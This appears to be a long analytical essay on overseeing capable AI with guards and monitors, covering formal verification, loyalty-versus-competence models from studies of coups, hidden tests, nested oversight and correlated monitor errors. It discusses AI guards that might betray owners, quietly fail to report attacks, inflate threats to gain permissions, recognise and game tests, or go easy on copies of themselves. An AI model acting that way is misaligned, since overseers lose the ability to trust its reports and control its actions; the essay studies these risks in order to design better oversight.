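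It is easy to prove that a robot that starts in the safe region never hits the wall. Whenever the AI keeps control, the test ensures that the robot will still be in the safe region at the next check. While the robot brakes, its distance to the wall and its remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so it stays in the safe region until it stops. The proof covers every command the AI could give, careless or hostile, so a more capable AI has no advantage as long as it can't interfere with the sensors, the brakes or the guard.

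The proof depends on how well the brakes work. If the floor is wet and they slow the robot by only 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. The guard still doesn't brake until the robot is 4.5 metres from the wall, so the robot hits it at about 2.6 metres per second. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes a dry floor. The designer could always assume a wet floor, but the robot would then have to move more slowly.

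Simplex is harder to apply to an AI that repairs software. The backup could be the last working version, but restoring it would also restore the flaw the AI was fixing. If the AI has already sent the company's passwords to an outsider, restoring old software won't make them secret again.

### Gatekeepers and ARIA's change of plan

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes similar guarantees for much more complicated systems. Designers would write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. For the robot, the world model is the equations of motion and the specification is that it must not hit the wall. A verifier would then check a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. A gatekeeper built this way would let a proposed action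 or program through only if it came with a valid proof.

ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. It hoped to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. By May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, considered timely international agreement less likely (*Safeguarded AI*). The programme now focuses on making society more resilient with tools for formal proof, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

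ARIA had also planned to fund AI systems designed to use its tools. Dalrymple, then the director, cancelled that part because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the proof tools. The programme's approach is thus to let very capable AI systems write the proofs and to keep the proof-checking software small.

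Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Ammann cites DARPA's HACMS programme, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system, and it is unclear whether AI will change that enough. A verified firewall would also be a much smaller achievement than a gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent.

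### When checking is easier than producing

A weak guard can check a much stronger AI's work if checking the work is easier than producing it. Sha gave the example of sorting. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify, but software can check that a list is in order by comparing each item with the next. For a million items, this takes about a million comparisons, while sorting them takes roughly 20 million. The guard must also check that the program hasn't changed or dropped any items. If the check fails, a slower program that people have verified can do the sorting.

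Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows how to recover the two primes from their product in a reasonable time on existing computers. A guard could therefore check an answer that it could not find itself.

Mathematicians can do something similar for control systems. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs, which shows that the system is settling down. Finding one for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking it is often much easier. Ammann wants AI systems to search for such certificates, including ones in the form of neural networks, while a small trusted program checks them. A dishonest AI could refuse to provide a certificate, but it couldn't get a false one accepted unless the checker had a flaw. The owner might lose useful work but would not have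 to trust the AI that did the searching.

Without a certificate, the attacker can have the advantage. A few lines of code can hide a fault that appears on only one 64-bit input, but a guard that tested a billion inputs a second would need about 585 years to try every possible input. A proof would cover them all at once. Dalrymple makes this point about training too, since a model can learn to pass a set of tests without writing correct code but can't prove that incorrect code is correct.

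A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and much of what owners want from an AI has never been formally specified. It is easy to write "the robot must not hit the wall" in mathematics, but harder to write "the agent must not mislead its user". Ammann expects that as proofs grow, trust will depend increasingly on their specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. An AI that helps write a specification could leave out the harm it will later cause. Someone also has to confirm that the proof applies to the software that is actually running.

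Some systems have no safe state to return to. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and cutting off a hospital's electricity to protect the grid may kill patients. The designer of such a system has to prove that a backup can keep it running, which is much harder than proving that a robot's brakes work.

Checking is also difficult when harm appears only later. An agent might make hundreds of small changes to another model's training data, each acceptable by itself. A guard like Scientist AI could try to predict the eventual damage, but its threshold applies to one step at a time. If the threshold were a 0.1 increase in the log-odds of harm, 50 steps that each added 0.09 would all pass. If those increases simply added up, they would multiply the odds of harm by about 90. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest, among other options, a total risk budget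 for the whole sequence. But the budget would cover only harm that the predictor foresees, so an owner worried about slow, subtle damage still needs a guard capable enough to understand the agent's plan.

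## Formal models of choosing between a loyal guard and an able one

Judging a capable agent's plans takes a capable guard, and a capable guard could do more harm if it turned on its owner. One way to weigh the two dangers is to add up the harm that the owner should expect from each:

$$L = A\,q\,H + t\,G$$

An attack comes during some period, such as a year, with probability $A$. The guard loses to the attacker with probability $q$, and a successful attack does harm $H$. The guard turns on its owner in the same period with probability $t$, and does harm $G$ if it turns. The owner should choose the guard with the smallest expected loss, $L$.

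### Comparing three guards

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm, while a guard that turned on its owner would do 200. The owner can choose a guard that is 400 rating points behind the attacker, 200 points behind, or level with it. By the chess rating formula, these guards lose 91%, 76% and 50% of the time. Their chances of turning are 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

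The expected losses are 18.4 for the weakest guard, 17.2 for the middle one and 20 for the strongest, so the middle guard is the best choice. With no guard, every attack would succeed and the expected loss would also be 20, so the strongest guard causes as much expected harm as it prevents.

Small changes in the numbers can change the winner:

| Case | 400 behind | 200 behind | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
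| Original numbers | 18.4 | 17.2 | 20.0 |
| Level guard's turning chance is 1% | 18.4 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Defender's position is worth 400 points | 10.2 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Guard harm is 1,000 | 19.2 | 25.2 | 60.0 |
| Position worth 400 points and guard harm of 1,000 | 11.0 | 14.8 | 51.8 |

If the strongest guard is as trustworthy as the middle one, it is the best choice by a wide margin. If a guard that changed sides would do 1,000 units of harm, the weakest guard is the best choice, and the other two are worse than having no guard. A defensive position worth 400 points makes the middle guard better than no guard again, but the strongest is still worse than none.

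An owner comparing a stronger guard with a weaker one can rearrange the formula. The stronger guard is better if

$$t_{\text{strong}} - t_{\text{weak}} < \frac{A\,H}{G}\,(q_{\text{weak}} - q_{\text{strong}})$$

The left-hand side is the extra chance of turning that comes with the stronger guard, and the right-hand side is the most extra chance the owner should accept. With the original numbers, the owner should accept up to 2.6 extra percentage points to move from the middle guard to the strongest. The owner should therefore choose the strongest guard only if its chance of turning is below about 3.6%. The choice depends on whether that chance is 3% or 5%, which an owner would have great difficulty measuring.

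The best guard also depends on the chance of attack. With everything else unchanged, the weakest guard is best when an attack is less than about 12% likely, the middle guard between 12% and 31%, and the strongest above 31%. A small firm that few attackers care about might therefore sensibly choose a weaker guard than a power company would.

A good defensive position reduces the need for a capable guard, but it may not change which guard is best. The advantage could come from seeing the attacker's internal activity, or from the attacker having to do something difficult without a mistake. A 400-point advantage raises the middle guard's chance of winning from 24% to 76%, and that guard remains the best choice at the original guard harm. Another 400 points would make the weakest guard the best choice. Extra ability is worth most when the contest is close. An extra 100 points raises an evenly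 matched guard's chance of winning from 50% to 64%, but raises it only from 91% to 95% for a guard already 400 points ahead.

The formula treats the guard's chance of betrayal as a fixed number, like the failure rate of a brake. It also assumes that attackers don't notice which guard they face and that a guard is no more likely to betray during an attack than at other times. A guard with its own aims might betray when an attack gave it the opportunity. Political scientists have studied this possibility in rulers' deputies and generals, who decide whether to be loyal after seeing what they would gain by betrayal.

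### Why a ruler might hire a mediocre deputy

In 2011 Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the tradeoff between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a ruler threatened by an outside enemy hires a deputy, the vizier, and decides how competent he should be and how much to pay him. The vizier learns more than the ruler does about the enemy's strength, and then either stays loyal or betrays the ruler.

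A competent vizier is better at assessing the enemy, so he is also better at judging when he would gain from betraying the ruler. The ruler can pay him to stay loyal, but a less perceptive vizier will stay loyal for less money. A complete fool would be useless because he would waste resources on enemies too weak to matter. Weak rulers have the most to fear from betrayal, so they settle for mediocre but loyal viziers.

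*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's two co-authors, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates.

Competence can also make betrayal safer. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a dictator whose chance of survival depends on how loyal a subordinate chooses to be. A competent subordinate has better prospects if the dictator falls, and so has less reason to protect the dictator.

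### When a strong enemy keeps an army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object to how Egorov and Sonin define competence. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a vizier is competent if he can tell how strong the enemy is, whether or not he is good at defeating it. If a mediocre vizier also made the ruler's defeat more likely, hiring him to save on pay would look like a bad choice.

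In their own model, a ruler first chooses a general from one of several social groups, some of which do better under her rule than others. She also decides how competent he should be and how many resources to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. After that, whoever is in power faces an outside threat, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion at home.

An army's strength is its general's competence multiplied by his resources. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so an army of strength 3 beats an enemy of strength 1 in 75% of cases. A general who seizes power and then survives the enemy gets a payoff of 1. A loyal general who survives gets a smaller payoff, $b$, which depends on how well his group does under the ruler. A general who loses to anyone gets nothing, and attempting a coup costs him $c$ whether or not it succeeds.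 He stays loyal if

$$b\,w \ge s\,w - c$$

where $w$ is the army's chance of defeating the outside enemy and $s$ is the chance that a coup would succeed.

A stronger enemy lowers $w$, which makes power worth less to a usurper because he would probably lose it again. Loyalty also becomes worth less, but if a coup is tempting at all, the value of seizing power falls by more, while the drawbacks of staging one stay the same. A strong enough enemy therefore makes a coup unattractive even to a general who would certainly have attempted one in peacetime.

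McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with $b = 0.25$, $c = 0.3$, palace guards of strength 1 and a general 16 times as competent as the ruler. Against an enemy of strength 1, the ruler would ideally build an army of strength 3. But the general would then expect a payoff of about 0.26 from a coup and 0.19 from loyalty, so he would rebel. The ruler therefore has to limit the army to a strength of about 2.2, which lowers her chance of defeating the enemy from 75% to 69%.

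Against an enemy of strength 4, the ruler's ideal army also has a strength of 4. An enemy this strong makes the general loyal, because he now expects 0.10 from a coup and 0.125 from loyalty, so the ruler can have the army she wants. She is still in more danger than before, because that army has only a 50% chance of winning.

If the ruler and the general both know how strong the enemy is, no coups happen in this model, because the ruler can always limit the general's resources enough to keep him loyal. She also always hires the most competent general available, since doubling his competence strengthens the army as much as doubling his resources but uses none of hers. A ruler who fears an able general should therefore still hire him, but give him fewer soldiers. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that rulers don't have to choose between loyalty and competence.

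The result depends heavily on competence and resources being interchangeable. In the model, an army of a given strength is equally dangerous to the ruler whether the strength comes from a clever general or from more tanks. If cleverness helped more with a coup than with a war, hiring the cleverest general could be a mistake. The model also assumes that a general has only the resources the ruler gives him.

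Coups become possible again when the general knows the enemy's strength and the ruler has to guess it. If she expects a weak enemy, she builds a small army, which stays loyal but will probably fail if the enemy turns out to be strong. If she expects a strong enemy, she builds a larger army and risks a coup if the enemy turns out to be weak. For example, if she builds the army of strength 4 and the enemy's strength is only 1, the general expects 0.34 from a coup and 0.20 from loyalty, so he rebels. Fear of a coup makes her hold back some resources even when she expects a strong enemy, so the army may also be too weak for that enemy.

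McMahon and Slantchev therefore blame coups on uncertainty about threats rather than on the threats themselves. This uncertainty is hard to avoid because rulers keep armies partly for their expertise in assessing enemies, so the general usually knows more about threats than the ruler does.

### Evidence from wars and crises

Coups are a common danger for dictators. Between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships, according to figures that McMahon and Slantchev cite.

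Two studies support the idea that outside threats reduce the danger of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev report that Piplani and Talmadge (2015) found coups less likely when a country is at war, and that Arbatli and Arbatli (2014) found them less likely even during an international crisis. McMahon and Slantchev think their model explains both findings, because a war leaves little doubt about how serious the threat is, and a long war leaves even less. During a long peace, the ruler and the generals can come to hold quite different beliefs about the threat.

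The studies themselves explain the lower coup rate differently. Piplani and Talmadge argue that soldiers fighting a war have fewer opportunities for a coup and are less certain who would join them. Arbatli and Arbatli argue that crises make a ruler's promises to the army more believable and rally people behind the government. Since these explanations also predict fewer coups, the lower rate doesn't show that generals were worried about having to defeat the enemy themselves. If the army was too busy or too far from the capital, the finding would be weak evidence about its loyalty.

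A threat doesn't always prevent a coup. In March 2012, Mali's soldiers overthrew their government during a Tuareg rebellion. McMahon and Slantchev use the case to show that an enemy doesn't go away when the government falls, since the new rulers still had to deal with the rebellion.

McMahon and Slantchev used Iraq to test the claim that rulers want competent generals. Saddam Hussein had appointed many officers from his own party and region, and they performed badly after he invaded Iran in 1980. He replaced many of them with better commanders. If he had accepted competent generals only because of the war, we would expect him to have removed them when it ended in 1988. Of the 27 members of the high command in 1987 and 1988, not counting Saddam, 11 kept their positions after the war, 8 were promoted, 2 retired and 2 died. McMahon and Slantchev couldn't trace the other 4. Even if Saddam purged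 all 4, he kept 19 of the 25 who were still alive.

This counts against the simplest account, in which a dictator gets rid of able officers as soon as he can spare them. But the evidence covers only a small group of men in one country, and it ends in 1990 or 1991. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so Saddam may have expected to need good generals again. The officers who had reached the top by 1987 had also presumably convinced him they were loyal, so they are a poor test of whether he would tolerate an able man he distrusted.

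Powell (2012) found that spending more on the armed forces did not make coups more likely to succeed. McMahon and Slantchev reply that the spending figures include salaries and pensions as well as weapons. Higher pay gives soldiers a reason to be content, while better weapons make a coup easier, so the total can't show the effect of either.

### Armies that stand aside

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) models a dictator who decides how much to prioritize military competence over protection against coups. When a popular uprising or a rebellion threatens him, the army can fight for him, overthrow him, or betray him without a coup by not defending him.

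Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because those armies may not defend them. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, since the new government needs soldiers too. Such an army has little reason to take risks for the old ruler, even if it would never attempt a coup, so he gains little from its competence.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who doesn't defeat the enemy gets nothing. Suppose instead that he would get 0.2 if he stood aside and let the rebels win, and still nothing if he fought them and lost. With a 50% chance of winning and a payoff of 0.25 for surviving under the ruler, fighting is worth only 0.125 to him, so he stands aside. If the rebels would kill him whatever he did, he would fight.

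Paine reaches a similar conclusion about which threats make an able army loyal. A radical movement that threatens the whole ruling elite can make the generals loyal, because they would have no place in the new regime if it won. Movements that would leave the officers in their posts don't have this effect, even if they are powerful enough to bring down the ruler. Paine therefore expects dictators to put competence first only in narrow circumstances, whereas McMahon and Slantchev expect them always to want it.

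The models disagree largely because competence has a different effect in each. It helps Egorov and Sonin's vizier recognise an opportunity, helps McMahon and Slantchev's general win fights, and gives Paine's army prospects under another ruler. A real general may have all these abilities, so it is easy to find historical examples for each model. An owner choosing an AI guard would have to ask which of these abilities the job requires.

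### What carries over to AI guards

In the political models, loyalty depends on what people stand to gain or lose. An AI guard has no salary, pension or career. If it has no aims beyond its task, rewards and punishments give it no reason to behave differently, and the owner should worry more about mistakes and instructions planted by an attacker. If it has other aims, threats or rewards might influence it, but the owner doesn't know what those aims are. Rulers can at least guess who benefits from their rule. South Africa's apartheid government, for example, allowed only whites to serve in combat roles. An owner has no similar way to guess which AI has the most to lose by betraying them.

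The most encouraging result, that a strong enemy makes the guard loyal, applies poorly to AI guards. The general in the model fears the enemy because it would destroy him too, but an AI that steals a company's passwords may not threaten anything the AI guarding them cares about. The guard might prefer the attacker to win if the attacker is a copy of it or wants something compatible with what it wants. So a dangerous attacker is not in itself a reason to trust the guard more.

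Paine's result seems to apply better. To stand aside, a monitor only has to report that it found nothing. Everyone notices when an army refuses to leave its barracks, but when a monitor fails to report an attack, its owner can't easily tell whether it was disloyal or just missed the attack. Even a guard with permission only to read and report could betray its owner this way.

For AI, the equivalent of McMahon and Slantchev's advice to hire the ablest general and limit his resources is to use the strongest model with few permissions. In the invented example, the strongest guard becomes the best choice if the owner can reduce the harm it could do from 200 units to below about 130 without making it worse at guarding. Such restrictions are easier to arrange for a monitor than for an army, because a monitor can often do its job without being able to change anything. They are harder to arrange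 for a guard that repairs software.

The advice fails if the guard can take what the owner withholds. Skill doesn't let a general create more tanks, but an AI that is good at breaking into systems might get itself more permissions. Competence is also free in McMahon and Slantchev's model, whereas a stronger AI usually costs more to run. An owner with a fixed budget may have to choose between a strong AI that reads a sample of transcripts and a weak one that reads them all.

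Owners of AI guards also face uncertainty about the enemy, and it could be a worse problem for them. A firm may learn about attacks mainly from its guard's reports. The guard could exaggerate the danger to get more permissions, or play it down to help an attack succeed. The firm can depend less on these reports by having people investigate a random sample of cases without seeing the guard's verdicts. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's.

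The clearest advantage an AI's owner has over a ruler is the ability to test. A ruler can't stage a thousand coups to see how often a general joins. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a model by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which an owner gives an AI a mixture of tests and real tasks without revealing which is which. If the AI can't fully remember its past and the owner can run enough tests, the owner does as well as if the AI's alignment were known. Some misaligned systems misbehave in a test and are exposed, while others behave well to avoid being caught.

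Suppose that 99 of every 100 opportunities to betray the owner are tests. An AI that can't tell the tests from the real opportunities should take one only if success is worth more than 99 times what it loses by being caught. This deters only an AI that minds losing something, such as its chance to act later. An AI that doesn't care what happens afterwards will keep misbehaving, though the tests should catch it quickly. The tests neither deter nor catch an AI that recognises them, as current models often do.

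In Egorov and Sonin's model, a vizier's competence lies in knowing when betrayal is safe. An AI guard that can tell a staged opportunity for betrayal from a real one has the same skill. More of this skill makes a guard harder to test but does not necessarily make it better at catching attackers.

An owner can also learn about a guard by running many copies of it. Showing with 95% confidence that a guard's chance of turning is below 3.6% a year would take about 83 years without a betrayal, even if the owner noticed every betrayal. A thousand copies could supply 83 years of experience in a month. But this calculation is valid only if the copies turn independently, as separate generals might. Copies of one model would probably turn in the same circumstances, so watching a thousand of them through a quiet month may reveal little more than watching one.

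This similarity also makes a betrayal more dangerous. McMahon and Slantchev note that people planning a coup must recruit others in secret and keep them from backing out, which may be harder in a large army, whereas copies of a model already share whatever aims they have. Suppose that a hundred guards each have a 1% chance of turning and would each do 2 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 units whether they turn independently or all together. But if they turn together, there is a 1% chance of losing 200 units at once, which is much worse for an owner who could absorb a few small losses but not one huge one.

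A developer can also try to change a model's aims by retraining it, whereas a ruler has to take generals' ambitions more or less as they are. In the invented example, retraining would only have to lower the strongest guard's chance of turning from 5% to below 3.6%. But the developer would have to show that the retraining had changed the guard's aims and hadn't just taught it to behave better in tests.

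### How much discretion to give an AI that may be misaligned

An owner who can't settle whether a guard is trustworthy can still limit how much depends on it. Fudenberg and Liang study this choice with a medical example in which a designer decides which patients should get a risky treatment. The designer knows from past data what share of patients benefit, but not how another attribute, such as diet, relates to the need for treatment.

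The AI has information about how patients' attributes relate to their need for treatment. The designer first chooses which attributes the AI may use. The AI then reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment, and the designer treats every group whose reported chance of benefiting is at least 50%. Each correct treatment counts as 1, each mistaken treatment as −1, and each untreated patient as 0. An aligned AI reports truthfully, while a misaligned one may lie to cause as much harm as possible, but its report has to agree with the past data or the designer will notice.

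Suppose that 40 of 100 patients need treatment, and an attribute separates them exactly from the 60 who don't. In the best case, an honest AI reports this, and the designer treats the 40 and gains 40. In the worst case, the AI reports that nobody in the group of 40 needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other group do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report matches the past data. The designer treats the 60 people who don't need it and loses 60. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get zero.

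The designer can reduce the danger by giving the AI an attribute that picks out only a few people. Suppose 25 of 100 patients need treatment and the attribute separates one patient from the other 99. A dishonest AI can get that one patient treated wrongly. It can't do the same to the other 99, because it would have to claim that about 50 of them needed treatment, when only 25 did in the past data. This limits the AI to at most 1 unit of harm, but also to at most 1 unit of good.

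When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, letting the AI influence more people raises the possible gain and the possible loss at a constant rate. A designer who gives fixed weights to the best and worst cases should then go to one extreme, because a compromise is never better than both. The AI should have enough information to identify everyone who needs treatment if the best case gets more weight, and no information if the worst case does. If a mistaken treatment did ten times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best case would need about 91% of the weight before the designer should trust the AI at all.

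When the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half, the AI has more room to lie. If 50 of 100 patients need treatment, it can get a group of 99 treated by claiming that just over half of them need it. A compromise can then be the best choice. In the example with 40 patients in need, an attribute that picks out 19 people limits the possible gain and the possible loss to 19 each. Switching to the attribute that picks out 40 roughly doubles the possible gain but more than triples the possible loss.

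Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer limit how much an attribute can reveal. If no more than a third of patients need treatment, a designer with intermediate worries should choose attributes that let the AI prove that a patient needs treatment but not that a patient doesn't need it.

A firm could use a similar check on a guard that recommends which agents to stop. Suppose the firm knows that about 100 of every 100,000 sessions are bad, and stops only those that the guard rates as at least 50% likely to be bad. If the guard's ratings must average to the known rate, it can get at most 200 of every 100,000 sessions stopped. A dishonest guard could make all 200 of those innocent sessions, but it could not shut down the whole company this way. The check depends on an accurate rate, however, and past data are of little use for estimating the rate of a new kind of attack.

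The medical example also treats an AI that wrongly advises against treatment as no worse than having no AI. This understates the harm of a guard that fails to raise an alarm, because a firm relying on it may have dropped other protections. Both kinds of AI in the model know the whole truth, so the model can't compare a weak guard with a strong one. It also covers only AIs that give advice. A guard with permission to stop agents or change software can do harm without persuading anyone, and checking its reports for consistency would not limit that harm.

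## Using weaker guards to check stronger ones

An owner can use more than one guard. A weak but trusted guard could vet a stronger one before the stronger one starts work, or several guards could watch the same attacker so that one catches what another misses. If either arrangement worked well enough, the owner could use a capable guard without much direct evidence about its aims.

### Vetting in steps

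In nested oversight, a trusted model vets a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, people trust it to vet a still stronger one, and so on up to the model they want to use. Engels and colleagues calculated how often such a chain would succeed, treating each step as a game of the kind they had rated, with the model being vetted as the attacker. The chain fails if any step fails, because a bad model that passes becomes the next guard. So if the steps are independent, the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

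Suppose that the final attacker is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point of game skill on both sides. Suppose also that the first guard and the final attacker have the same rating in the game. The game must then favour guards, giving them a 400-point advantage over attackers of equal general ability. If the chain has $n$ equal steps, each attacker is $400/n$ points more capable than its guard, so the guard's remaining lead in the game is

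$$400\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

With one step, the attacker's greater ability cancels the guard's whole advantage. With two, the guard keeps half of that advantage at each step and wins 76% of its games, so it has a better than even chance of winning both. Further steps help less because the guard's lead can never exceed 400 points. Even with that lead it wins only 91% of the time, so each extra step carries at least a 9% chance of failure.

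If the game gives neither side an advantage, nesting lowers the success rate from 9% with one step to 6% with two steps across the same gap. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in such a game when both sides gain equally from general ability. Even if the game gives guards an overwhelming advantage, the best number of steps is only about 2.3 for every 400 points of gap.

A chain also needs models at intermediate capability levels. Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump from Opus 4.6, and a developer facing such a jump may have no model in between to vet first.

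Engels and colleagues applied the calculation to their four games, using the best number of steps for each. At a 400-point gap, they estimate success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing at random. These percentages are extrapolations, but they fall far short of the safety standards Engels and colleagues mention for other dangerous technologies, such as the US target of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years.

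The best number of steps depends on the game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where guards gain more from general ability than attackers do, it keeps rising as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, where attackers gain more, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but one step is best for larger gaps.

Developers would have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each chain had a 57.7% chance of success, the chance of getting through two generations without a failure would be 33%. Even with a 95% chance each time, a failure would be more likely than not within 14 generations. Developers might be able to recover from one failure, but Engels and colleagues are concerned with cases where it would mean losing control permanently.

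They also warn that the steps may not be independent, which could make errors compound or partly cancel. In the two-step example, the chain could succeed as much as 76% of the time if both steps always succeeded or failed together, or as little as 52% if their failures never coincided. Correlation between steps can therefore help a chain. But if the first guard helps to train the second, it might also pass on its blind spots, making the second step less reliable than expected from the guard's rating.

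### Guards that miss the same cases

For guards working side by side, correlation does harm. Suppose that two guards watch the same attacker, either can raise the alarm, and each misses 30% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 9%. More generally, if each guard has a miss rate of $m$,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means the misses coincide only by chance, and a correlation of 1 means both guards always miss the same attacks. At 0.5, both guards miss 19.5% of attacks, more than twice as many as if they were independent.

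Correlated failure raises the rate at which both guards miss an attack by a larger factor when the guards are good. Two guards that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but about 1 in 200 if their failures had a correlation of 0.5.

A second guard also adds false alarms. If each guard flags 5% of innocent transcripts, together they could flag almost 10%. An owner should therefore compare the pair against a single guard set to flag more transcripts, which might catch as many attacks for less money.

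Unfortunately, language models' mistakes seem to become more alike as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this across 130 models. They couldn't simply count how often two models agreed, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure builds on an earlier one that corrects for this:

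$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{chance}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two guards that each miss 30% of attacks would agree on 58% of them by chance. If they agreed on 79%, $\kappa$ would be 0.5, the same as the correlation in the example above. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

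The researchers divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Two strong guards can still be better than two weak ones, even when the strong guards' misses are more correlated. If two weak guards each miss 30% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, about 13% of attacks get past both. If two stronger guards each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.8, about 8% get past both. But adding the second guard reduces misses by less than a fifth in the strong pair, compared with more than half in the weak pair.

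Similarity can also make a judge lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from a large Llama model. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A firm that uses its newest model to watch other copies of that model may therefore have a lenient guard, even if the guard doesn't intend to protect them.

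In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones that had already been trained for the task. The strong models' average score rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although their weak teachers scored only 79.2%. They improved more on tasks where teacher and student had made different mistakes. A weaker model can therefore contain information that a stronger one lacks, which is a reason to use it to check the stronger one's work.

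All these experiments use questions with known answers, and the similarity measurements come from multiple-choice tests. Two models that make the same mistakes on an exam might still notice different signs of an attack. Goel and colleagues also point out that their findings are correlations, and that proving similarity is the cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

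### Choosing guards that differ

The obvious way to reduce shared errors is to get the second guard from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It also finds, as Goel and colleagues did, that errors overlap more between accurate models.

Later studies are less encouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that choosing judges from different model families doesn't consistently make their errors more varied. Training the same model twice from different random starting points helps even less, giving error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If guards behaved like these judges and each missed 30% of attacks, two different models would both miss about 14%, and two versions of the same model about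 17%. Using different models is worth doing, but both figures are well above the 9% expected if the guards' errors were independent.

Forecasting is a more extreme example. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But with errors this similar, the three models probably don't provide independent opinions, even though they come from different companies.

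Adding many more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would do about as well, so the figure is weak evidence of their combined knowledge. It is therefore also a weak reason for an owner to investigate whenever any guard raises an alarm, and an owner who did so would have to deal with every model's false alarms.

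Pairing models that differ in how readily they give a verdict may help more than pairing models from different families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested setups in which some models proposed verdicts and another audited them. An auditor from Google's Gemma family shared at least as many errors with a Qwen judge as auditors from the Qwen family did. Replacing a single judge's verdicts with the audited ones helped most when the two sets of errors overlapped least, with a gain of 10 points at an overlap of 0.34 and 3 points at 0.65. The useful difference came from pairing a model that tended to withhold verdicts with one that gave them readily. The study tested only six combinations and two judges, so this result is promising but may not generalize.

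Diversity statistics can also mislead. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) warns that they can partly reflect the models' capability, since accurate models both agree and fail together. A firm choosing a second guard would learn more by testing both guards on the same known attacks and counting those that neither catches. This count could still understate the risk, because a real attacker may look for cases that both guards miss.

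### Would guards protect the systems they watch?

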